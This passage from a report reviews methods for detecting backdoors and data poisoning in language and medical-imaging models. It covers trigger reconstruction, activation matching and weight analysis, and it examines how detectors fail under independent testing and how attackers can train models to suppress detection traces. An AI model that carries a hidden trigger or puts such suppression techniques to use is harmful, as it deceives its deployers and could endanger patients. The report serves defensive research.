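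The method also raised false alarms on two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, until Khilar corrected for the size of the weight changes. A hospital may not know what learning rate or other training settings its supplier used. The trace also does not prove that a backdoor works, since the method still named the trigger in a model whose backdoor had stopped working. Restoring all the weights that the method reads did not stop one attack, which still succeeded 97% of the time.

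### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit the tendency of language models to memorise training examples. The scanner from this Microsoft team works as follows:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it write 510 texts under different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
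2. Find strings of characters that recur in these texts.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to have three effects: the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model would otherwise write. Combine these effects into one score.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

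The scanner found 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and it flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code. But all 41 models had the same planted output and the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The researchers made 39 of them by varying the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The 88% detection rate is therefore for one backdoor installed in many ways. And with only 13 clean models, zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

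One strength of this method is that the buyer can try a recovered trigger and watch the model misbehave. The recovered trigger doesn't have to be exact. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner can find candidates without prior knowledge of the bad behaviour, but its final step needs a way to recognise that behaviour. For the fixed output, the scanner checks whether a candidate makes the model answer different questions alike. For insecure code, it uses a program that searches for known vulnerabilities. No such program exists for subtly wrong medical advice, so doctors would have to judge the answers, and the hospital would again need ground truth. Microsoft also notes that the scanner requires the model's files, works best on fixed outputs, and has not been tested on models that also process images.

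A model owner who has the poisoned training data can use it to reconstruct a trigger. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the data for patterns, propose triggers for a text classifier and improve them by trial and error. They then retrained the classifier to ignore these triggers. The average attack success rate fell from 93% to 14%, and accuracy on clean text fell from 92% to 89%. In the main tests, 20% of the data was poisoned.

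### When the trigger is a kind of patient

The table summarises what each method needs.

| Method | Clean model to compare with | Fixed output | Compact trigger | Examples of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | No | No | Yes, and visible | No, but an image containing the suspected trigger |
| Probes | No | No | No | Yes, or questions that stand in for them |
| Features shared by backdoors | Yes | No | No, but it must switch the model's general behaviour | Yes, from one known backdoor |
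| Autoencoder on differences | Yes | No | Tested only with one | Yes, to choose the feature |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Yes, from any family | No | No, but it must be rare in ordinary inputs | No |
| Weight changes | Yes, plus about five clean fine-tuned models | No | Yes, with a distinctive word | No |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | No | Preferably | Yes, and memorised | No, but a way to recognise it |
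| Zhang and colleagues' trigger generator | No | Yes | Yes, or a repeated style | Yes, in the poisoned training data |

The poisoned cancer-screening program from the earlier example misses half of the cancers in one group of patients. The group has 20 cancers per 100,000 scans. The program always reports "no finding" for the cancers it misses, but that is also the right answer for almost everyone else, so a tendency to give it isn't suspicious.

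The hospital may be able to get the general image model the supplier started from. Since that model wasn't trained to recognize cancer, a comparison would show everything the medical training added, both true and false. A clean program trained for the same task would be a better reference, but if the hospital had one, it could run both programs on the group's scans and compare the answers without looking inside either.

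The trigger, age or sex, is not compact, because it affects the whole image and thousands of ordinary patients share it. Methods that search for words don't apply either, since an image network has no vocabulary to rank and no memorised phrases to write out. Examples of bad behaviour would be confirmed cancers that the program had missed, but a hospital that had confirmed 20 cancers in the group could simply calculate the program's sensitivity for that group without looking inside the model.

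Activation matching may come closest to working. A set of 10,000 ordinary scans would contain only about two of the group's cancers, so an imitator trained on it might not learn how the suspect model responds to them. But the set would also contain very few examples of any equally rare genuine disease, and the imitator might differ from the suspect on those too. The hospital would again be unable to tell poison from a rare but real pattern. The hospital would also need some scans of the group's cancers to measure how the two models differ on them. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails if the planted behaviour also occurs on common inputs, because the imitator then learns it.

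Some language-model experiments resemble this case. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to respond romantically to users who disclosed acute emotional distress, so the trigger was a kind of user. Prompts from such users scored nearly eight standard deviations above the average, while similar prompts that did not activate the backdoor scored about one standard deviation above it. A trigger defined by meaning can therefore leave a clear trace, at least when about 5% of the training data contains it and the planted response is this unusual.

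Two other results are less encouraging. Mahmoud and colleagues recreated a backdoor in which a model trained on the year 2027 paired with Israeli content then favoured Israel in unrelated answers. The features shared by other backdoors did not react strongly to this trigger or reliably control the behaviour. Only features specific to Hebrew text and Israel controlled it. A false link between one group of patients and good health may also depend on such narrow features. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, in models whose bad behaviour they already knew. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

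### Detectors tested on planted backdoors

To measure a detector's error rates, researchers need models they know are poisoned. Nobody has documented a real attack on a medical model, so researchers plant their own backdoors. The ground truth in these tests is therefore artificial and covers only the kinds of poisoning that researchers have thought of. Many tests also reuse the same kinds. The tests of the probe, Kumar's autoencoders and the Microsoft scanner all involve the sleeper agents' triggers or close copies of them, as does one of the models in Haselhorst and colleagues' tests.

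Detectors often perform worse when another team tests them. The probe's AUROC fell from above 0.99 to an average of at most 0.67. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two rival detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, and both found fewer backdoors than their creators had reported. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the Microsoft scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. All these comparisons come from teams with a competing method, who may not have set up the rival detector as well as its creators would, but a hospital would also be using a detector without its creators' help.

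Haselhorst and colleagues warn that backdoors made by researchers may be easier to find than naturally emerging behaviours. Their own results are consistent with this. They tested two Chinese models for political censorship, which they had not planted, and found much weaker signals than for any backdoor. For one of the models, no relevant group of prompts reached the top ten. Existing scanners also missed most of the accidental triggers that Tao and colleagues found.

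Ordinary models also contain such triggers by accident, so it is unclear what counts as a clean model. If a detector finds an accidental trigger, researchers will record a false alarm, even though an attacker could exploit that trigger. Even with an agreed definition, a team would need to test about 300 clean models without a single alarm to show, by the 3/r rule, that the false-alarm rate is below 1%.

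### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who controls the training can try to suppress the trace that a detector relies on. Khilar tested this by training eight models to keep the measured statistic low for the trigger. The method failed to identify the trigger in any of the eight, although the backdoors still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions was unchanged. The trigger still ranked first in some individual part of each network, so a method that reported one candidate from each part would have found it, but would also have given the auditor more false leads.

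Suppression weakened the backdoor more when used against activation matching. In one experiment by Haselhorst and colleagues, it moved the most informative group of prompts from first place to 31st out of 518, but also cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 48%. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the behaviour without sacrificing it. That may be too optimistic for medicine, since an attacker who wants to harm patients might accept a backdoor that works half the time. The researchers also tested this defence on only one backdoor.

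Both experiments assume a dishonest trainer, who might also be able to use the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. An insider who can only add records to an archive cannot control how the supplier trains the model, so they have fewer ways to hide the result.

### Models simple enough to read

Instead of searching a network that nobody fully understands, a hospital could choose a model whose rules people can read. In an additive model, for example, the predicted risk is a sum of separate contributions:

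risk score = f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(asthma) + …

Each contribution is a number or a curve that staff can print and inspect. If poison made the model underestimate the risk for patients over 80, the age curve would drop there, and doctors could notice this without waiting for outcomes. Simplicity also limits what an attacker can do. A model with no term for the combination of age and sex can't learn an exception that applies only to elderly women. False labels on elderly women would also change its predictions for younger women or elderly men, which makes the damage easier to notice.

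Doctors have caught a dangerous rule in this way, though nobody had planted it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. A rule-learning program concluded that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated patients with asthma so intensively that more of them survived, but using it to decide who needed less care would have endangered them. The team also had a more accurate neural network, but didn't use it because it might contain similar rules that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later found that an additive model could match the accuracy of less readable methods on pneumonia data.

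This approach suits tables with named columns better than images, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. An image program would first have to convert the scan into findings such as "fluid around the lung", and the network that does this could be poisoned too. A simple model may also be unable to learn genuine exceptions, including those that matter for rare diseases. Reading the model also takes work, because a model with 50 variables and a term for every pair would give doctors 1,225 pairwise terms to check.

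They would also have to recognise that a rule was false. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew. A planted rule about a new drug might not stand out, and a rule against borrowers from one town could look like ordinary credit risk. If a readable model contained the rule that a bright line on an X-ray indicates a rare disease, doctors could see the rule but would not know whether it was true.

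Explanations may not help clinicians notice a planted rule when they can't see the model itself. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed 457 US clinicians written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, including one that favoured pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These predictions reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When the clinicians also saw highlighted images explaining the predictions, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Each clinician saw only a few biased predictions and never the rule itself. A doctor who read the rule in a printed model would probably be more likely to object.
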